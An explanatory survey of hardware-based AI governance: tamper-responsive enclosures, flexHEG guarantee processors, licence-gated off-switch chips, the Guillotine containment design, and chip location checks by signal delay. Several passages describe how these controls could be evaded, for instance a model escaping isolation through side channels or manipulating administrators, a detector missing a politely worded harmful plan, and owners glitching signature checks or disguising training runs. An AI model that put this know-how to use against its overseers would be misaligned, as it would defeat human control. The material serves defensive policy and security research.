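# Custom hardware or ordinary hardware for AI safety measures

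## What it means for a safety measure to depend on special hardware

Developers, regulators and governments use technical safety measures to monitor AI systems and stop them when necessary. Many of these measures are software that runs on chips and servers AI companies already own. Others need hardware designed, built or attached for the purpose. Researchers disagree about which kind is more robust. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because all software runs on some chip, so "depends on special hardware" can mean several things.

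Safety measures differ in how much they depend on special hardware. A software monitor is a program that reads an AI model's output and raises an alarm or withholds the text when it finds something dangerous. A company can install one on ordinary servers without buying anything, and can switch it off just as easily. By contrast, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes an AI accelerator (a chip built for training and running AI models) that stops computing unless it has recently received a signed licence from a regulator or some other authority. Nobody can add this off-switch to a chip already in use, but the owner of a chip that has one can't simply delete it.

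### Trust, tampering and the machine's owner

Ordinary computer security mostly assumes that a machine's owner wants it protected. In AI oversight, the owner may be the party a regulator is checking, so the regulator needs some part of the machine that the owner can't secretly change.

When a secure computer starts up, each piece of code verifies the next before handing over control. Nothing verifies the first component, which is called the root of trust and usually holds a secret key. The glossary entry *roots of trust* from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the manufacturer fuses keys into Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre accelerator, and the chip checks the signature on its own firmware (the low-level code that operates the device) when it starts.

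Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, which others can check. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from an internet standards body, divides attestation among three parties. An Attester produces evidence about itself, a Verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party decides whether to trust the Attester. In AI oversight, the Attester might be an accelerator in a data centre and the Relying Party a regulator in another country. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), a standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, allows the record behind such a statement to include hashes (short numerical fingerprints) of the device's software and firmware, along with its settings.

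The regulator can use a matching fingerprint to confirm which program the machine loaded, but not whether that program is any good at catching dangerous behaviour. Anyone who extracts the signing key can also forge flawless statements for a machine that is running a different program.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, describes it as a secure and isolated environment that keeps outsiders from reading or changing code and data in use. It is interesting for oversight because, as Ansari notes, the protection is meant to hold against the operating system and even the owner of the hardware.

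Someone may also attack the hardware physically, for example with a drill. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* notes that engineers treat "tamper-proof", a phrase popular in marketing, as an aspiration and prefer to speak of specific techniques. A tamper-evident device is one on which interference leaves an irreversible physical change that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive device immediately erases its keys or disables itself. The nShield Solo XC, a commercial card for guarding cryptographic keys, does both. Its epoxy coating shows damage, and Entrust's manual *Physical Security* explains that the card wipes its unprotected secrets and enters an error state if it detects abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage, a failed sensor or a low battery. Because the card cannot distinguish an attack from a neglected battery, either one triggers this response.

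The protection a regulator needs depends on whether it is verifying how a developer has used its chips or enforcing a promise about future use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, because inspectors would catch any large-scale interference. A promise about future use needs a tamper response that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules. Otherwise the developer could keep its promise until the day it breaks the seal, then violate it openly and keep using the chips.

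### Four degrees of dependence

Some safety measures need only software. One is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program or a person reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls on models in use, finds no counterpart to it among hardware controls. The monitor can run on any server, but outsiders have only the company's word that it is running.

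Some software measures depend more on hardware because they use security features already on commodity chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes "offline licensing", in which modified firmware disables an accelerator unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The scheme needs verification of firmware signatures, secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version without the licence check. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features, and the paper estimated that existing chips with them could support licensing within a year. The scheme requires no new hardware, but it probably requires the chipmaker's help, since the chip accepts only firmware with the right signature.

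Add-on devices are separately made hardware that technicians attach to existing servers or networks. One example is the guarantee processor, a proposed auxiliary chip that monitors an accelerator and checks for compliance with agreed rules. It would come as a card that fits a spare server slot or replaces the usual network card.

The measures that depend most on special hardware need newly designed chips or machines. Examples are Petrie's licensed accelerator and the fullest version of the guarantee processor described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip.

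The same idea can therefore depend on special hardware to different degrees. Licensing has been proposed in both firmware and silicon, and the guarantee processor can be a plug-in card or part of the accelerator itself. This often causes confusion, because people can easily attribute the firmware version's short timetable and the silicon version's strong security to a single measure.

Petrie and Aarne sort the options in a similar way, into software, firmware, retrofitted hardware and integrated hardware. But what they call software runs inside a trusted execution environment, so it already depends on features of the chip. They note that such software can give an auditor evidence of what a developer ran, but can't prevent the developer from running something else without the checks. A measure that has to enforce rules, and not only verify what was run, usually depends more heavily on hardware.

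### Dependence for security and dependence for speed

A measure depends on hardware for its security if its guarantee fails when the hardware is flawed. NIST's overview page *Roots of Trust* says that a vulnerability in an underlying component can compromise every security mechanism that relies on it. Firmware licensing depends on hardware in this way. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip is checking the signature. On a device without defences against this, the check passes and the unapproved firmware runs, even if the licensing code has no flaws.

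A safety measure can also depend on special hardware only for speed, so that it still works without the hardware, but slowly. For example, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to convince an outsider that a model got a certain score on a safety test without revealing the model. The outsider checks the mathematics and doesn't have to trust the chip that produced the proof, because a faulty chip doesn't make a correctly designed proof easier to forge. Ansari reports that Shavit, who proposed a way of checking large training runs, judged such proofs too inefficient at that scale. A chip built to produce them faster would help a great deal.

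I don't want to make speed sound like a minor convenience, though.

A monitor that takes a minute to check each answer can still audit yesterday's logs, but it can't stop a harmful action that takes a second. Some measures need special hardware for both speed and security. A guarantee processor that encrypts everything leaving an accelerator has to keep pace with network cards that, by Petrie and Aarne's figures, handle up to 800 gigabits a second. An ordinary processor could do the same encryption more slowly, so the dedicated circuits are needed only for speed. The processor also needs a protected key for security, which extra computing time can't replace.

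### Ordinary chips that were once special

Commodity hardware means chips and servers that manufacturers sell in volume for general commercial use. Bespoke hardware serves one purpose, here safety or oversight. Data-centre accelerators are commodity hardware by this definition, but Petrie and Aarne are right to call them "specialized hardware" because they do one family of calculations very well. They became ordinary because there was a mass market for those calculations.

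Security features can also become commodity hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose built-in hardware keeps out unauthorised applications. It also finds that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that oversight would need. However, commercial features of this kind typically offer little defence against a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the chip. A licence check would become commodity hardware too if chipmakers put it into every accelerator they sold, because whether a chip counts as custom depends as much on its market as on its circuits.

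### Four parts of robustness

A robust measure resists attack. It also fails safely, meaning that a breakdown leaves the AI system under control and doesn't cause new harm. It covers the hardware in use, and continues to do so as owners replace their machines. It also keeps working after the loss of a supplier, whether the supplier goes bankrupt, falls out with a government or stops making the part.

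Petrie's licensed chip does well on some of these and badly on others. It should resist attack well, because an attacker would have to disable most of thousands of small circuits without damaging the logic around them. Identical circuits share any design flaw, a problem engineers call common-cause failure, so Petrie would mix several designs on each chip. The chip also stops when its licence runs out, which is safe if the danger is the AI running, but less safe if people were relying on it. But the chip depends on the licensing authority as a supplier, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed all the licence keys would disable the chips permanently. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. The design is for future accelerators, so it covers none of those already in use.

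A software monitor has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can cover existing servers immediately and doesn't depend on any particular chipmaker staying in business, but the servers' owner can remove it.

### How ready the hardware measures are

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the broadest attempt in this literature to separate mechanisms that exist from those that have only been proposed. It covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari uses the term "hardware-level" loosely, since the list includes export controls and identity checks on cloud customers. Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a bare concept) to 9 (a proven system). Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

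| Rating | Readiness levels | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud usage records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering of computation, guarantee processors, off-switches |
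| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Some mechanisms get two ratings, depending on the version. A classifier that distinguishes AI training from other computing work is rated deployable when the customer cooperates, because it has reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. It is rated only near-term for customers who disguise their work, since nobody has systematically tested that case.

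The main finding is that many of the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are not ready to deploy. A domestic regulator can accomplish a lot with records that cloud providers already keep, because it can order them to hand the records over. Rival states have no such authority over each other, so a treaty needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the other side. Ansari considers on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors and off-switches among the most useful mechanisms for this purpose, but all of them still require R&D. Physical inspection and some controls on chipmaking equipment are well suited to a treaty and can be deployed now.

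Drawing on an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues, Ansari allows 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to spread them widely enough. This would have to happen while advanced chipmaking is still concentrated in a few companies, because that concentration would let governments insist on new features. Ansari suggests it may erode between 2032 and 2036, but these dates are scenarios and shouldn't be given much weight.

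The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without input from an expert panel, and secret projects may be further along. I still expect a second rater to agree with the broad ordering, because the difference between a billing record and a chip that no one has fabricated is obvious.

A control can also be ready for use without being robust. In the September companion survey, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 controls on models in use already have a commercial technical basis in production, but none of the 20 rates as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

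## The case for purpose-built chips and machines

The case for purpose-built hardware starts from the fact that a machine's owner can copy, change or switch off its safety software. A company may promise a regulator that it will monitor every model it runs, or a government may promise a rival that it will train no model above an agreed size. If only ordinary software backs the promise, the owner can break it at any time, and outsiders may not notice. Supporters of purpose-built hardware want some part of the machine to keep working as agreed even if the owner no longer wants it to.

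O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas people can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. This makes chips well suited to safety measures. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules aimed at them would barely affect other computing.

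The argument for purpose-built hardware matters most between rival states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview of a 2025 proposal by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, argues that major powers won't restrict their own AI developers unless they can see that their competitors are doing the same. Inspections close enough to show this would expose secrets on both sides. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only who had complied, but there is no institution the major powers all trust enough to do this. The paper instead proposes a device beside each chip that would examine the chip's work locally and release only a signed conclusion, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The device could also block forbidden work, which would help with terrorists, who may not care about punishment,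 and with states powerful enough to resist it.

Some advocates of hardware-based measures don't insist on new chips. O'Gara and colleagues count a firmware update as "hardware-enabled" if it relies on security features already in the chip. The proposals below go further because an attacker with money, skill and physical access to the chip may be able to defeat those features.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

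The proposal, usually shortened to flexHEG, puts the guarantee processor and the accelerator inside a secure enclosure to prevent the owner from tampering with either. In the integrated form, the chipmaker puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator's chip or circuit board. Petrie and Aarne expect this form to be the most secure, because signals that never leave the chip are much harder for an attacker to alter. Integration would also make it harder for smugglers to divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is installed.

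The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with its own signing key. It reads data going to and from the accelerator, checks it against the agreed rules, and signs a certificate if the work complied. Petrie and Aarne want it to be small and separate so that people who distrust the chipmaker can audit it. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the full design of an accelerator, but the guarantee processor could be open source without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and compare scans of them with the published design. Another option is to fit three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them, and accept the majority result.

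Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter an AI accelerator. Everything passes through a buffer that a "guarantee processor" can read, and the guarantee processor can stop the flow. Monitoring a single accelerator from outside this path would reveal little, since almost everything an AI chip does looks like multiplying matrices. The guarantee processor can work without details of the accelerator's internal design, so chipmakers would have to share less information and engineers could adapt the interlock to new chips faster.

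The interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure. When chips form a cluster, each guarantee processor creates a temporary key and sends it only to approved recipients, so no other chip can read the traffic. The guarantee processors therefore have a reliable record of which chips are working together.

The computing power this encryption needs depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting each byte takes about 75 operations. On an H100, encrypting traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring accelerators and about 11% for the connection to the chip's own memory. An interlock further from the chip has less data to encrypt, but it can also monitor less of the chip's activity.

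Even a perfect view of the data doesn't show that the accelerator did the calculation the developer described. So in the most ambitious version of flexHEG, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of the results. To keep up with one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. That is a lot for a component that is supposed to be small and easy to audit, but Petrie and Aarne say less could work.

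### Counting operations across many chips

The guarantee Petrie and Aarne work out in most detail is a limit on the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps, or FLOP) that go into a model. Regulators already use this number as a rough measure of capability. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But regulators depend on developers' own figures. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training one model, or describe one large training run as several unrelated ones.

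The count would work like this:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again, which erases any stored data.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero. The count then rises as its accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the count for each.
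4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

Logging each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's result would arrive marked 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million sources would be only about 30 megabytes, whereas a full record of every operation in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would grow by about a gigabyte each second.

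A developer could still cheat by taking the result of one training run out and bringing it back, disguised as ordinary data, for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign a fingerprint of it, or that the interlock could accept only data that had existed for a certain time. If the hardware stopped every run at 10^26 operations and outside data had to wait three months, reaching 10^27 this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

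The scheme can also support a claim that something did not happen. If the logs account for the full capacity of every chip in a data centre, and none of the logged work contributed to a forbidden training run, the run can't have taken place there.

One weakness is that the calculation assumes each interlock can count its own accelerator's operations accurately, whether from the chip's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. Another is that a developer could train several smaller networks separately, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system. According to the overview paper, which raises this problem, such a system would probably perform worse than a single network of the same total size, so a stricter limit might compensate.

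### Changing the rules later

AI changes too quickly for anyone to set the rules permanently at the factory, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. An ordinary phone accepts an update if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG device would require signatures from a set number of approved parties, such as five out of seven governments, and would count each signer only once. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite, and an update could change who approves the next one. The mechanism doesn't settle the political question of which governments or companies should hold the keys.

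An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine updates with expiring licences, each of which names the oldest version of the rules that a device may run. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for three months at most. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give operators more work.

Some chip owners would want protection from the rule-makers too. The overview paper suggests a "baseline ruleset", a list of permitted uses that no later update can take away. But if the baseline contained a security hole, nobody could impose a fix.

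### Verifying the past and binding the future

Inspectors who want to verify past use only need to be able to detect tampering. A developer that opened a few enclosures could report those chips as lost, but it could not do the same for a large part of a data centre. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring could be adapted fairly simply. Researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but breaking one seal in a laboratory is much easier than breaking thousands without anyone noticing.

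A government that has decided to openly abandon an agreement doesn't care whether inspectors find broken seals. It may assign thousands of experts to defeating the chips' protections and, once they find a method, use it on every chip it owns. A promise about future use therefore needs a tamper response. The response has to disable the accelerator and destroy the signing key, which the attacker could otherwise use to forge certificates.

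One way to detect an attack is to run a fine mesh of wire through the enclosure wall and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the chip:

- Capacitors could release a surge of voltage into it. This needs no change to the accelerator chip.
- The chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny components that form a permanent connection when they receive a high voltage. Setting them off would leave the chip unable to work. The chipmaker has to include them from the start.
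- A layer of nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, could melt critical parts. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

They also consider a gentler design that needs no battery. The device would derive its secret key from the physical properties of its enclosure, so damaging the enclosure would destroy the key and leave the chip unable to decrypt the firmware it needs. But an attacker who obtained one usable copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single employee of the chipmaker, could use it to unlock every device. Deriving the key may also take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond.

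Heat and repairs are more ordinary problems. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through a wall that is meant to keep everything out. A large enclosure around many accelerators is quicker to design than one around each chip, but accelerators break, and operators would prefer never to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. The enclosure could hold spare accelerators, though this works better in some network layouts than in others.

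False alarms also become much more expensive. When a cryptographic card wipes itself by mistake, its owner restores the keys from a backup. An enclosure that burned out its accelerator by mistake would destroy the most valuable part of the server.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Licensing is simpler than checking what a model does. The license has to expire unless it is renewed, because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block any command to stop. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

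*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, an earlier paper by Petrie, describes a chip that checks its memory for a valid, unused licence whenever it starts up or runs out of permitted use. The chip adds the licence's allowance to a meter, which counts down with each tick of its clock. Ansari describes a version from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. The RAND researchers compared it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features.

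The firmware design makes its check in one place, so an attacker who defeats that check unlocks the whole chip. Petrie later spread the check across thousands of separate "security blocks" on the accelerator. Each block controls a small function that the chip needs. One might send packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address.

Each block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the part of the chip that the block controls stops working, and the chip's results become useless.

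The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25. The public key that checks the signature is permanently wired into the block. An attacker can read it but can't use it to create a licence, because that requires the authority's private key. This is an advantage over devices that have to hide a secret inside the chip.

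The blocks are also small. Researchers have built circuits that check this kind of signature with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, plus a little for the rest, a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would make up 0.5% of the total. The figure leaves out the circuits that carry random numbers and licences around the chip, although Petrie thinks an existing on-chip controller could manage that traffic. It also doesn't account for the work of placing the blocks so that no useful calculation can go around them.

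One of the alternative blocks Petrie would mix in uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. A hundred monthly licences would expose at most half the secret, so an attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits. Guessing the others would take roughly 2^25, or 34 million, attempts, which is about a year if the block allows one attempt a second.

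Petrie aims to stop an attacker who wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, such as a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. Someone who ruins several accelerators and spends months unlocking one gains little. Petrie also aims to stop a government working openly on chips it holds, but considers this harder and doesn't promise success.

### Many blocks or one enclosed processor

In Ansari's comparison, the blocks are more secure because there are many of them, but they lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary. The guarantee processor is easier to shield because it is in one place, but for the same reason one successful attack on it may be enough. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator if all traffic had to pass through it.

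The more important difference is that the guarantee processor can examine the work on the chip, while a security block has no information about it. A block can't distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast, so the authority has to decide in advance whom to trust. The processor can count operations, compare data with an approved list and let some work continue while it stops the rest. This requires a good deal of software, and software has bugs, whereas a block's logic is simple enough for a small team to check thoroughly.

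A chipmaker could use both. Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra defences for the blocks, and a guarantee processor could supply the evidence on which the authority bases its licences. Adding more blocks would not protect against theft of the authority's private keys, because the thief could issue valid licences for every block that relied on them. Petrie suggests splitting control of the keys among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

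A lost connection would also eventually stop the chips. To guard against this, Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and having a backup way to deliver new ones, such as a satellite link or somebody carrying a storage device into the building.

### Guillotine: hardware to contain the model

FlexHEG and the licence blocks protect against the owner of the machine. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) instead describes a computer built to contain the AI model running on it, which might escape, by accident or on purpose.

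Cloud companies already keep customers apart with a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in isolated compartments. On a normal server, the hypervisor and the software it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. They also share caches, which hold recently used data, and branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next. One program's activity leaves traces in these parts, and another program can sometimes work out secrets by measuring them, a type of leak called a side channel. A capable model might use side channels to study the hypervisor and find a way out of its compartment.

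Guillotine runs the model and the supervisor on different cores, with separate memory and caches. No wire runs from the model's cores to the supervisor's memory. The supervisor's cores have private connections that let them pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time or cut their power. They can also prevent the model's cores from creating new executable code, which is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself while it runs.

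The model has no direct access to networks, disks or even GPUs. To use one, it writes a request in a small shared area of memory and signals the supervisor. The supervisor reads the request and carries it out "if the request is reasonable", then puts the result in the same area. The hardware limits how often the model can send signals, so it can't overwhelm the supervisor. GPUs do most of the computation when a large model answers a question, so passing every GPU request through the supervisor could slow the system down considerably. The paper has no measurements of the delay.

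Because of the separation, the supervisor doesn't have to share processor time between programs or divide up one pool of memory, so it can leave out much of what makes ordinary hypervisors complicated. Mickens and colleagues want it small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Researchers have verified other small systems, including seL4, but doing so takes a great deal of labour.

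If the supervisor suspects trouble, it can isolate the model further. There are six levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its approved channels under normal supervision |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | All channels close, but the model's cores stay on so that the supervisor can examine them |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery unplugs the network and power cables |
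| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

The supervisor can tighten the isolation on its own but can't loosen it. Seven human administrators control a separate console, where it takes three votes to tighten the isolation and five to loosen it, so a model that manipulated two or three people still couldn't get its isolation loosened. Like Petrie's licensed chip, Guillotine stops when something fails. The supervisor's cores and the console exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the supervisor detects an error in its own operation.

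By design, separation removes the side channels that depend on shared cores and caches, direct attacks on the supervisor's memory, and direct use of outside devices. The best argument for building these protections into silicon is that they don't depend on anyone spotting an attack.

Guillotine relies on a "black-box" detector to decide whether the model is misbehaving, and the paper deliberately leaves the detector's inner workings open. The candidates Mickens and colleagues mention include programs that look for suspicious prompts, remove dangerous text from answers, or monitor or alter the model's internal calculations. People already use or study all of these software methods on ordinary servers. Guillotine would protect them from interference and give them a better view of the model, but it wouldn't make them better at recognising a harmful plan that is politely worded. If the detector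 misses the plan, the model stays at the standard level and the supervisor delivers the model's output as usual.

Guillotine also does little to constrain an owner who doesn't want it, because they can run the model on a normal server. Mickens and colleagues therefore propose laws that would require potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine machines, with remote attestation and physical inspections to check compliance. Those checks would need the kind of verification that flexHEG's designers are trying to build.

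### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built a complete version of any of these designs. Ansari rates guarantee processors and off-switches as still needing R&D, and cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Guillotine, a workshop paper, describes an architecture but presents no chip, simulation or test against a model.

FlexHEG has one partial prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a device that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution from the outside. Power use is hard to fake without physical changes, and its pattern may help identify the type of work the accelerator is doing. But the device has no interlock on the data path, and they give no figures for its accuracy or its resistance to cheating. The overview paper cites another prototype, in which an evaluator tests a model without seeing its weights and the developer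 never sees the test questions. This prototype runs on confidential-computing features already available in commercial chips, so it supports the case for ordinary hardware at least as much as the case for custom hardware.

Many of the parts already exist. IBM and Private Machines sell four tamper-responsive devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. They still think a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they can't estimate what it would cost per device. The four devices protect small cryptographic processors, and nobody has shown that the same protection works around an accelerator running at 1,200 watts.

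Petrie is an author of both flexHEG papers, both licensing designs and the report by O'Gara and colleagues. Agreement among these five works that the approach is feasible should therefore count as closer to one informed opinion than to five.

Dalrymple originally imagined flexHEG as a device with no software bugs and perfect resistance to tampering, which would enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. The overview paper concludes that early versions can't achieve this. Nobody should trust a new device that much before it has been widely used, so inspectors would need to visit, and they would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. These measures would give up much of the privacy that made the original idea attractive.

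The paper also acknowledges that flexHEG could govern only the largest AI projects, since determined people will always find some unmonitored chips. Even on a monitored chip, the device can examine only the computation. If a customer uses a model to search a program for security holes, the record looks the same whether the customer plans to repair the holes or use them to break in.

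## The case for ordinary hardware with safety added in software

Software can add safety measures now to many of the machines that AI companies already own. Nobody can add a new circuit to the accelerators in those machines, and new on-chip mechanisms would take years to develop and spread. If somebody finds a hole in a monitoring program, developers can release a corrected version within days, whereas a flaw in a hard-wired circuit stays until the owner replaces the chip. Software also gets faster as ordinary chips do, because a program written for this year's accelerators will usually run on next year's.

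But software protects less well against an owner who wants to cheat. The difference depends on the measure, and the most developed one checks where chips are.

### Checking location by signal delay

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying through shell companies in countries where the sale is legal. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency behind US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale.

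GPS works badly for verifying where AI chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal. Real signals may also fail to reach chips inside a data centre. Phone masts and wifi routers can locate a device to within a few hundred metres, but a chip would need an antenna to use them, and attackers have often fooled these methods too.

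The report recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the reply.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. A correct signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, the reply can't be an old recording.
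4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in the time.

The signal has to go there and back, so the calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

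If a server receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request over fibre, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the true limit is 800 km, but the server has to allow 1,000 km unless it knows the signing time.

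All these delays make a chip look further away than it is. A smuggler can add to them by holding back the reply, but can't make the chip look closer, because nothing travels faster than light. This suits export control. If an owner claims that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip has to reply quickly to a server there. Beijing is more than 4,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 27 milliseconds. A busy network might make a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur look too distant, but the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

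The landmark server has to be close enough to the chip for the result to rule out restricted territory. If the server is next door to a data centre and the nearest restricted territory is 600 km away, a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is outside that territory. If the regulator assumes that every signal goes through fibre, a reply within 6 milliseconds is enough.

That assumption isn't always safe. IAPS warns about dark fibre, cable that a company can use privately without the congestion of the public internet. A regulator who judged distance by ordinary internet delays could conclude that a chip on such a cable was much closer than it really was. Using the speed of light in fibre prevents this error, but a microwave link could still beat the fibre limit because its signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light. Only the 1,500 km limit in the first example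 is physically impossible to beat.

Measuring delay locates a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. IAPS considers this good enough to show that a chip isn't in a restricted country, and recommends adding the feature for that purpose as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world is harder, and several problems remain unsolved.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that location checks are of little use during shipping and storage, when the chips are switched off and can't respond. A register of chips and their owners would help officials see which chips had never responded or had stopped responding. Mobile networks already do something similar when they refuse to connect a phone whose identity number is on a list of stolen devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification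 Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there. This doesn't reveal where the systems are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together.

### What location checks cost

IAPS estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a much higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different things, since Transformer treats the lower one as the cost of a firmware update alone. Transformer also describes a successful demonstration on H100 chips that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks. If rented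 servers are secure enough, a regulator might not need to buy any.

Even the highest figure, $12.5 million, would buy only about 330 of the 8,000 chips that went to Russia, which cost about $37,500 each.

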